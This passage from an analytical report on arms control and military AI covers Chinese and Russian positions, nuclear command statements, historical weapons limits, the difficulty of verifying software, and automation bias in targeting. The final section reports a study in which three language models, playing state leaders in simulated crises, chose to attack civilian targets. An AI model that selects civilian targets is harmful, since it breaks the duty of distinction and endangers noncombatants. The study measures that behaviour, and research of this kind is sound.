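The state-owned defence company CETC claimed in September that China was moving from small swarm demonstrations to large-scale deployment. CETC has an obvious interest in that claim, but the article discussed in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) also warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. Manufacturers displayed attack swarms and fighters that can fly without a pilot at the Zhuhai air show, though some of the systems were still prototypes (*China displays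 swarm and strike drones at air show*, 2026).

### Who decides in the PLA

The little evidence available suggests that China's leaders do not want to give up control. Writers in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, have complained that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command. They point to Ukraine's Delta, a digital system that gives units a shared picture of the battlefield. But DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

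A party that requires its officers to get permission before acting seems unlikely to let a program attack without it, though this is an inference and the opposite is also plausible. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer software that follows headquarters' orders exactly, and the newspaper's complaints show that some in the military want faster decisions.

Even if the Chinese Communist Party insists on control, its aim is to control its own forces. It might forbid a drone swarm to start a fight with the US Navy while caring much less about how many civilians a program puts at risk. The PLA may therefore have strict limits that no foreigner, court or supplier can enforce. Such limits would contradict the claim that China accepts none, but the approach would still be power-based.

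### Russia's position and its drones

Russia comes closer to fitting the claim. It holds that existing international humanitarian law is enough for autonomous weapons and that states need no new treaty. The paper it submitted in 2022 on applying international law to such weapons is included in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia accepts that people should control these weapons, but it mainly objects to outside authority and wants each state to choose how to exercise that control.

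Russia and the United States both opposed two UN resolutions on military AI in late 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This makes it awkward for the United States to cite Russia's refusals as a reason for its own.

In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution excludes military uses, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The exclusion is weak evidence about Russia's military plans, because the American-led AI resolution that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 also excluded military uses.

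Russia has used attack drones in Ukraine that are described as autonomous. ZALA advertised its KUB drone as able to recognise types of object in real time. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a computer built around a chip from the American company Nvidia.

ZALA wants customers and Ukraine wants tighter sanctions on the components, so both have a reason to overstate how autonomous the drones are. Investigators can prove from wreckage which chip a drone carried, but it is much harder to prove that no person picked the target. Russia has also attached fibre-optic cables to many of its drones, which keep the pilot in control despite jamming. It seems to use whatever gets through Ukraine's defences, whether or not a person picks the target, which suggests indifference to limits more than a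 policy of removing people from the decision.

### The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons

The clearest limit China has accepted jointly with the United States concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

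China's official summary also included the nuclear commitment, Dawn reported, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from the American account. Russia was not part of the commitment.

The statement required little of either side. A US memorandum had already prohibited using AI to bypass nuclear launch procedures, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* explains, though China had resisted a public declaration for months. Leaders also have a personal reason to agree, because letting a machine decide would mean giving up their own power. They would gain almost nothing by doing so, and a mistake could destroy their country. In the game between two states, this is the case where restraint is best whatever the rival does.

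Limits on AI in conventional weapons require much more. An army at war may make thousands of targeting decisions a day, often with jammed communications, and automating some of them can give it a real advantage. Any limit would also have to specify which decisions need a person and how long that person should have to make them.

A government may be tempted to automate even nuclear weapons if it fears that a first strike would kill its leaders and prevent it from retaliating. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee retaliation, although by most accounts it still needed people to carry out the launch.

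### Why nobody can check it

No outsider can readily confirm that either government is keeping its word. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that nuclear states are reluctant to disclose anything about their command systems, which they design to be isolated and opaque. An inspector who could examine the software would also learn how to attack it. No leader has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so ordinary operations offer no record of launch decisions to check, and the first visible breach could be a nuclear attack.

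The statement also covers only the final decision. Suppose a president has six minutes to respond to a warning, and an AI system has produced both the warning and the list of options. Both governments could say they had kept their promise, because the president made the decision. But automation bias could have determined the president's choice, and an enemy could have set off the warning by feeding the system false data.

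In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to cover those earlier steps with Resolution 80/23, which demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

RSIS reports that Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first, while the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. They all seem to want to be able to use AI in the systems that inform a launch decision, even where they have agreed to keep it out of the decision itself.

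### What followed in 2026

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. In September they added plans for a channel to communicate about AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). A channel like that could help during an accidental clash, but it doesn't restrict any weapon.

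Trump and Xi made a broader promise after meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major" military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule limited to major actions would keep a person in the decision to invade an island, but might not require one for each strike once the invasion had begun.

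China's account was vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" but did not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and said the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent has an interest in presenting the trip as a success, so the part of this promise that covers conventional weapons is much less certain than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

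### Misjudging a rival

Governments display weapons to deter their enemies but keep the rules for using them secret, so foreign analysts see many Chinese drones and almost none of the orders that restrict them. One foreign defence executive said of the Zhuhai displays that "at a certain point military rivals have to assume it's real, and dangerous". Defence companies profit when their customers are worried, but this reasoning is common and defensible.

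A government that is unsure of its rival may also act, out of caution, as if the rival were unrestrained, even when it isn't. In the assurance game described earlier, two peaceful governments can both deploy because neither trusts the other enough.

The United States made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. In the late 1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers. The Kennedy administration had already sped up American missile programmes, and the Soviet Union later built the large force that Americans had feared.

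This kind of error is easier to make with military AI, because satellite images can show how many launchers a country has but not whether an officer has to approve a strike. China can make the same mistake about the United States. A Chinese planner who reads that the Pentagon considers slowness a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" might conclude that the Americans have abandoned limits, and overlook the orders that still bind their commanders to the law. If China then loosens its own rules, American officials will have better evidence for what they already believed about China.

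## What made earlier limits on weapons hold or fail

Rivals who deeply distrust each other have sometimes kept to limits on weapons. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other in battle during nearly six years of fighting. They also promised not to bomb civilians, but those promises lasted about a year.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that whether a limit holds depends on how much states want it and whether they can sustain it. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military usefulness. A limit is easier to sustain if it is clear, armies can obey it in practice, only a few states have to agree, and each can see what the others are doing. Scharre and Lamberth think armies hold back in wartime mainly because of reciprocity, the fear that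 the enemy will respond in kind.

### Submarines and bombers

Before the First World War, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to give warning and get the crew to safety. Submarines could hardly do this. They depended on stealth, were easy to ram or shell once they surfaced, and had no room for another crew.

German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the war. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so surfacing to give a warning was dangerous. In February 1915, in retaliation for a British blockade, Germany declared that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 people. American protests brought a partial lull in the attacks, but in January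 1917 Germany gave up restraint altogether, hoping to break the stalemate.

Governments put the same rule into treaties in 1930 and 1936, although it had become no easier to follow. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey it, but he loosened the order within weeks because merchant ships were again armed and could now radio a submarine's position to the British navy. The United States, which had protested strongly in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

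The limits on bombing failed in a different way. A 1907 treaty banned attacks on undefended towns, and in September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all agreed to President Roosevelt's request that they not bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended. Poland could do little in return. Hitler at first allowed attacks only on military targets in Britain, which was much more able to retaliate.

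In 1940, British bombers were attacking railways and refineries in German cities, but so inaccurately that they also hit people living nearby. On 24 August, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain responded by bombing Berlin, and Hitler then ordered mass attacks on British cities. Each government believed it was only retaliating. According to Scharre and Lamberth, neither had suddenly decided that bombing cities was in its interest. Because the rules allowed some bombing and forbade the rest, a navigation error looked the same as a decision to escalate.

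### Why gas was different

In 1899 states meeting at The Hague banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it to the enemy trenches. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. Britain responded with its own canisters, and soon both sides were firing gas shells, which the ban clearly covered. Gas killed about 90,000 people in that war, less than 1% of the dead.

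The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned all use of gas in war, though many governments reserved the right to retaliate. It was no more binding than the 1899 rule, yet the main powers largely kept to it in the Second World War. By then armies knew that gas would not win a battle against soldiers with masks, so using it would gain them little and bring retaliation. The ban was also unusually clear. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom. Gas was also easier for leaders to control than bombers, because they could keep it in depots, while bombers were in constant use by crews who made mistakes.

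Restraint was weaker where the victims could not respond in kind. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Syria's government later used it on its own people. But reciprocity doesn't explain everything. According to Scharre and Lamberth, both sides used chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning possession and sending in inspectors. By 2022, the inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of the stockpiles that states had declared. Inspections have greatly reduced stocks but have not prevented every breach, since Syria used chemical weapons again after joining the convention.

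### Two limits that have lasted

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though no general treaty ban binds the states that have them. Scharre and Lamberth think disarmament has failed because nuclear weapons, though more horrible than gas, are far more useful. Other conditions help restrain their use. Retaliation could destroy the attacker, only nine states have the weapons, a rule against any use is clear, and the whole world would know at once if anyone broke it.

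Fear of retaliation is probably not the only reason nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam against enemies that had none of their own, although the Soviet Union, which had them, supported those enemies.

The ban on blinding lasers is a much smaller achievement. In 1995 the parties to the CCW prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Many armies could build such a weapon, but none has fielded one. The ban still allows "dazzlers" that blind a soldier temporarily, so an army can get much of the same effect without breaking it. It also came before any army depended on the weapon. No country at war has badly needed a blinding laser since then, so the ban hasn't faced the kind of test that the submarine rules failed.

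### The landmine and cluster-munition treaties

States first tried to regulate how armies used landmines. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) required armies to keep mines away from towns or mark the minefields. Many ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Campaign groups then pressed for a complete ban on antipersonnel mines, the kind that a person sets off. Only 14 states supported a ban at a CCW conference in 1995, so the campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a treaty outside the CCW, and 122 countries signed it in 1997.

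The Mine Ban Treaty led states to destroy or remove more than 53 million mines, though China, Russia and the United States never joined. It still seems to have influenced the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that American forces had used antipersonnel mines only once since the 1990s, in Afghanistan in 2002. In December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth needed only a memo to rescind the policy that had restricted their use.

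The war in Ukraine put the treaty under much more pressure. Russia's minefields helped blunt the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023, and Ukraine, a party to the treaty, laid mines too. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving so that their forces would have "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). All four and Finland had left by early 2026, the most exits ever from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again.

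The Mine Ban Treaty's withdrawal clause was meant to hold states to their promise in wartime, but it gave the most threatened ones a reason to leave before a war began. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties said the treaty did not allow this. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, argue that Ukraine's difficulty helps explain why its neighbours left while they still lawfully could.

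Even so, 162 countries are still bound by the land mine ban, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The states that left all lie on or near the border of Russia, an enemy that never accepted the ban, so they got no restraint in return for keeping it.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has had a similar history. These weapons scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode and can kill people years later. By 2022 no party to the convention had used them, but Russia, which never joined, was using them in Ukraine. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025, a step that a statement on ReliefWeb called unprecedented. Poland was considering leaving too, as Xiaodon Liang reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (2025). The convention still has 124 members, according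 to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026), which also reported rising civilian casualties.

Both treaties state a simple prohibition but define the banned weapons in complicated terms. The cluster-munition ban says "never under any circumstances", but its definition exempts some weapons that release fewer than ten guided submunitions, partly so that countries such as Australia could keep shells they already owned. Scharre and Lamberth think the simple prohibition makes the ban stronger. But a definition can also be so narrow that the ban covers almost nothing, as with China's five-part definition of autonomous weapons.

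### Stigma and the spread of norms

Governments condemned gas much more strongly than high explosives, which killed far more people, and military usefulness can't easily explain the difference. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the stigma drew on a much older revulsion against poison, and that refusing to use gas became a mark of belonging among "civilised" nations. A 1922 treaty that never took effect supports his argument, calling gas "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world".

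Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to see the first use of nuclear weapons as something their country did not do. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state complained about the taboo and wanted to break it down, which suggests that they felt constrained by it. But leaders may also avoid first use because they fear outrage at home and among allies, and records of such discussions rarely separate that fear from a belief that first use is unacceptable.

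Stigma takes time to work. The 1899 ban on gas, for example, had little effect in 1915. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how a norm can grow stronger. Campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade some governments. Once enough states have accepted the norm, often about a third of them, others follow in a cascade, partly to protect their reputations. In the last stage, internalization, people obey the norm without debating it. In the case of landmines, one of the paper's examples, about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and twice as many signed the treaty that December.

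The withdrawals since 2025 show that a cascade of states can sign a treaty well before its norm becomes habit. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, warn about "norm signalling", in which a government endorses a norm to help its reputation but doesn't change what it does. The five European states went further and gave up their mines, but their commitment to the ban lasted only as long as they felt safe. The number of governments that endorse a declaration on military AI is therefore a poor guide to how many would keep to it in a war.

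### The realist reply

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security, offer a simpler account, in which states keep the limits that require them to give up little. On this view, a long record of compliance may only show that a limit was easy to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a version of this argument in 1996, suggesting that states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little more than what the states would have done anyway.

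Limits on weapons have often lasted only as long as states had little military need for the weapons. Japan's rulers almost entirely gave up guns for some 250 years from the early 1600s, when the country faced almost no foreign threat, and took them up again soon after American warships arrived in 1853. Henry VIII restricted gun ownership in England in 1523 and reversed the policy twenty years later, when he went to war with France. The ban on blinding lasers puts armies at very little disadvantage, and the states that left the Mine Ban Treaty were those for which giving up mines had become a serious disadvantage.

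Expanding bullets are harder for realists to explain. Police forces prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have mostly done without them in war since an 1899 ban. A realist can answer that ordinary rifle bullets work well enough. That may be true, but it needs evidence beyond the fact that states kept the ban. Otherwise realists could explain any limit that held in the same way, and their theory could never be shown wrong.

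Limits that require little sacrifice can also fail. Scharre and Lamberth judge that the bombing of British and German cities did little to win the war, and both governments had wanted to avoid it. They would have lost little by holding back, but the limit was unclear and an accident set off retaliation. Restraint seems possible when states give up little, but it isn't guaranteed. A clear rule can help states keep a limit that is already in their interest.

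### What seven cases can support

Seven cases are a small basis for a general rule. Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of those combinations. The factors also tend to occur together. Gas in the Second World War had a clear line, strong stigma, likely retaliation and limited usefulness, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The cases are not independent either. The landmine ban served as a model for the cluster munitions ban, and the gas ban built on old prohibitions against poison. Scholars also score the factors knowing how each case turned out, which makes it easy to rate gas as uniquely horrible after a century of treaties against it.

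Scholars studying much the same history have listed different factors that affect whether limits on weapons hold. Sean Watts names six and Rebecca Crootof names eight, and Scharre and Lamberth build on both. Watts and Crootof agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor, so that finding has more support than the rest.

The record supports a second, narrower conclusion fairly well. Rules that let armies keep a weapon but restrict its use in battle have mostly failed for submarines, bombers and mines, and a similar rule for incendiary weapons has had mixed results at best. Complicated rules lasted longer in peacetime treaties between two countries. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles worked for decades. It collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations, when both sides were also worried about China, which had never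 signed.

This is worrying for military AI because most proposals for human control are rules about use. But there have been too few wars to estimate the probability that a new limit will hold.

### The factors applied to military AI

The table applies the six factors to three uses of AI. The entries are judgements based on the earlier cases and on how these systems work.

| Factor | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems | AI in nuclear command |
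|---|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | High, especially when jamming cuts the link to a pilot | High, and spread across many ordinary tasks | Low for automating the launch decision, higher for warning and planning |
| Perceived horror | Fairly high, because a machine selects the victim | Low, because a person formally decides | Very high |
| Clarity of the line | Poor, unless states ban a narrow category | Very poor | Clear for the launch decision, blurred for the steps before it |
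| States needed | Many, since drones are cheap | Many, since much of the software is commercial | Nine |
| Ability to verify | Low | Close to none | Close to none |
| Reciprocity | Possible, if the enemy can recognise a breach | Weak, since breaches stay hidden | Strong fear of nuclear war, but no visible breach to answer |

The submarine is the closest precedent for autonomous weapons. The old rules required a submarine to surface, which took away its only advantage. A rule that a person must approve every strike would similarly handicap a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, because the drone would have to turn back or miss its target. Armies may accept such a rule in good faith and still drop it in the first month of a serious war.

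A narrower ban might do better, such as one that forbids weapons that attack people without human approval but not those that attack only vehicles or missiles. The blinding-laser ban was similar in that it prohibited one effect and left armies other ways to fight. Soldiers ride in vehicles, though, so the distinction would still need careful drafting. States would also have to act soon, because a ban is easier before armies rely on a weapon, and Russia and Ukraine have already used partly autonomous drones in combat.

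Almost every factor works against limiting decision-support systems. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" in war to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, when nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops broke the promise. Similarly, the same decision-support program may schedule fuel deliveries and rank targets. These systems also inspire little horror, because an officer still approves each strike.

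A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches has better prospects. Only nine states need to agree to it, the rule is simple, and leaders have their own reasons to keep it. States have gone decades without using nuclear weapons, but that offers only limited reassurance, because a breach of this promise would be far harder to see than a nuclear strike.

Sweijs and Romansky list six obstacles to norms for military AI, and most of them make one of these factors worse. A clear limit is hard to define because AI has many uses and there is little agreement on what counts as AI. Its inputs, including data, code, chips and skilled people, are difficult to control. Companies as well as armies build and spread it, so a limit needs cooperation from many more parties than a nuclear treaty does. Outsiders struggle to tell whether an army has used AI. Governments hesitate to give up what they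 think could be a decisive advantage over rivals.

The last obstacle Scharre and Lamberth identify is that AI develops faster than governments can write rules. The Hague ban on gas shells had the same problem, since its drafters did not foresee gas released from canisters. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest that early bans describe a weapon's purpose and avoid technical details that may change.

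### Why software is hard to verify

Autonomous and remotely piloted drones can look identical, so an inspector would need access to the code to check whether a drone waits for an operator to approve each attack. Even then, the check could only cover the day of the visit, because the army could remove the approval step from all its drones with a software update the next morning. Inspectors can't simply demand that an army freeze its software, because the army has to fix faults and adapt to new jamming. Breaking a missile treaty, by contrast, requires building missiles, which takes time and leaves signs that satellites can see.

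The 1925 Geneva Protocol had no inspectors, but soldiers knew when they had been gassed. A rule requiring human approval for drone strikes would be harder to check, because victims have no comparable way of knowing whether a person approved the strike.

Scharre and Lamberth discuss several partial remedies. Inspections would be more useful if monitoring equipment could detect later changes to the software, or if engineers built the approval step into the hardware. States also worry that inspectors will learn a weapon's weaknesses. Future methods might let inspectors check how a program behaves without revealing the rest of it. Britain and Norway worked on a comparable problem when they used a mock nuclear weapon to test how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled it.

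Another approach is to limit something inspectors can see. Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. States afraid of autonomous swarms could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. This would be far easier to verify, but states would be much less willing to accept it because their armies would also lose the remotely piloted drones that Ukraine and Russia now depend on.

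Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to check. States could agree how close an unmanned ship may come to another country's vessels, and crews could see whether it kept its distance. Such a rule could help prevent accidental clashes at sea, but it wouldn't reveal how a program in a command post had chosen its targets. Neither would controls on advanced chips, though they could slow the training of large models. As Sweijs and Romansky note, older processors can run AI that developers have already trained.

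Logs come closest to recording human control. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, include logbooks and after-action reviews among the tools that armies already use to govern their forces' conduct. A log could record who approved a strike, what evidence the screen showed and how long the person looked at it. If an officer approved forty targets at three seconds each, an investigator would have good reason to doubt that anyone had checked them. But the army keeps the log, and a rival has no reason to trust a record that its enemy could edit or withhold. Logs are therefore better for helping courts, legislatures and commanders control their own forces than for verifying a treaty.

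Confidence-building measures are less demanding. Governments can exchange information about their rules, talk regularly about accidents, or, as Persi Paoli and Afina suggest, publish an unclassified summary of their military doctrine on AI. These steps might correct a rival's worst assumptions, but they would not reveal that a government was lying. Nobody has shown that any of these remedies could detect a hidden change in software even 22% of the time, the detection rate that sustained restraint between patient rivals in the repeated game.

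## How wartime use changes what counts as human control

Armed forces often say that people control their AI because an officer approves every strike. How much control the officer has depends on what the screen shows, how many proposed strikes arrive in an hour, and how superiors treat an officer who keeps rejecting them. Armed forces mostly settle these matters while they buy software, train crews and fight, often long before any government writes a rule.

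### Norms that come from practice

In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that militaries have defined human control in practice through the way they use AI. States have endorsed the principle in several declarations without saying how much control is enough. After years of routine use, a certain amount of control comes to seem normal, and people stop discussing it. Bode calls the result a social norm, as distinct from the legal norms in treaties and written principles.

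Air defence is the oldest example. In the 1960s planners worried that low-flying missiles would reach a ship before its crew could react, so engineers began automating tasks. On the French Crotale system, software detects and tracks the target, and the operator has limited time to override its selection. Bode notes that 89 states now operate air defence systems, and an operator often has only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. Crews had already worked this way for decades when diplomats began debating human control over such systems in the mid-2010s.

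The operator's job became harder as machines took over more of it. Someone who has had nothing to do for hours must suddenly judge whether the machine is right, without having followed how it reached its answer. Bode links problems of this kind to the shooting down of three airliners, including an Iranian one hit by the US warship *Vincennes* in 1988, killing 290 people. But the *Vincennes* is an imperfect example, because the ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing while members of the crew reported that it was diving.

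Newer weapons make it less clear who is in control. At least 15 militaries have loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used one type, the Turkish Kargu-2, to attack fighters without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, answered that an operator carries out every mission, but it had earlier advertised the weapon as having "both autonomous and manual modes".

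In an interview with Ruigrok (2026) in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that engineers often decide during design whether an operator can see why a program reached its answer and how to question it. The army can make only limited changes once the system is in use. The army then trains new operators to work with whatever the engineers provided, and the next buyer treats that as the standard.

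Researchers can observe what armies do much more easily than what armies think appropriate, which weakens Bode's account. A navy may give an operator two seconds because it considers that adequate, or because the missile will arrive in three seconds. Practice can also move toward more control, as when the US Army took its Patriot batteries offline in 2003. And a habit that suits ships firing at missiles over open sea need not carry over to strikes on lists of people. The theory is most persuasive where armies do carry the habit over, treating a person's approval of each strike as enough control without asking what that person could know or change.

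### From data to strike

The officer in the command post approves or rejects a program's proposals near the end of a long process. By then, analysts and sensors have filled the database over months or years. If somebody recorded a building as a barracks in 2012, the officer may see "barracks" on the screen with no sign of how old the entry is.

A program can also detect something correctly and still mislead people about what it means. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting, detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were labourers driving home from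 an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he told the truth, the software was still right that a vehicle was there, but it could not show why.

Next, the program nominates targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguishes tools that organise information about the battlefield from tools that suggest what to do about it. Tools of the second kind narrow an officer's choices before the officer decides, because nobody reviews the options the program left out.

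The officer then reviews the proposed target, and has less time for each one as the number of targets grows. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Officers could use the time the software saves to examine each target more closely, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, fears that ambitious officers will use it to make more decisions instead, according to *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026).

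Real approval requires the authority to refuse, which an officer can have formally without being able to use it. Approving a proposed target takes a click and no explanation, but an officer who rejects a dozen may have to explain to an impatient commander why the target list is short. Refusing is even harder if the screen hides the evidence, because the officer then has only a feeling with which to challenge the system's score.

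Minutes or hours may pass between an officer approving a strike and the weapon arriving, and civilians can enter the target area in that time. The officer keeps control only if somebody is still watching and can call off the strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk comes after the strike, when nobody checks the result. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing work can make the same errors faster.

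An army can truthfully report that its software has become more accurate even as it carries out more wrong strikes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headquarters receives 100 proposals a day, of which 5% are wrong, and its officers catch 80% of the errors. One wrong strike a day gets through. New software halves the error rate to 2.5% but produces 500 proposals a day. If the officers still catch 80% of the errors, 2.5 wrong strikes a day get through, although each proposal is half as likely to lead to one. If the officers are so rushed that they catch only 40%, 7.5 get through.

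### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested who is most likely to trust a machine too much. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI program, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded, and they registered their predictions in advance.

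Horowitz and Kahn found that people's response to AI advice depended a good deal on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the adviser's competence was described also made a difference. If soldiers behave similarly, a short training course could leave an officer worse off than no course, by replacing suspicion with unearned confidence.

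Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI, but that may be too hopeful. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They warn that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors, though they think better training, design and procedures can reduce it. Airline pilots and air-defence crews train for years, so expertise evidently doesn't remove the problem.

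Experiments with soldiers are rarer. In 2023 the American army officer Paul Lushenko surveyed senior officers at US war colleges and found that they could support the use of AI weapons they did not much trust. This danger differs from automation bias, because an officer who doubts a system may still go along with it if everyone expects the army to adopt it. In an older simulation, which was closer to the work of operating weapons, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported in 2007 that people redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight performed noticeably worse when each managed 16 missiles than when each managed 8 or 12.

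A laboratory experiment can establish that a condition changes behaviour, because researchers assign it at random and know the right answer to every question, whereas in war often nobody knows the right answer even afterwards. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public, with no enemy trying to fool them and no superior waiting. An officer has better training and much more reason to be careful, but may also be twelve hours into a shift and looking at a proposal after 299 that seemed fine. Some of these differences would lower the error rate and others would raise it, so nobody should apply a laboratory error rate to a headquarters. It is safer to use such experiments to decide what an army should measure in its own exercises, such as how often officers reject a target that the trainers know to be false.

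### When a language model picks the targets

Drinkall tested three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, by having them play state leaders in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Over several turns, each model chose from a list of actions that included attacks on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and scored the chosen attacks by their simulated civilian casualties.

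All three models attacked civilian objects, which the duty of distinction forbids. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90. The models' average casualty score also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

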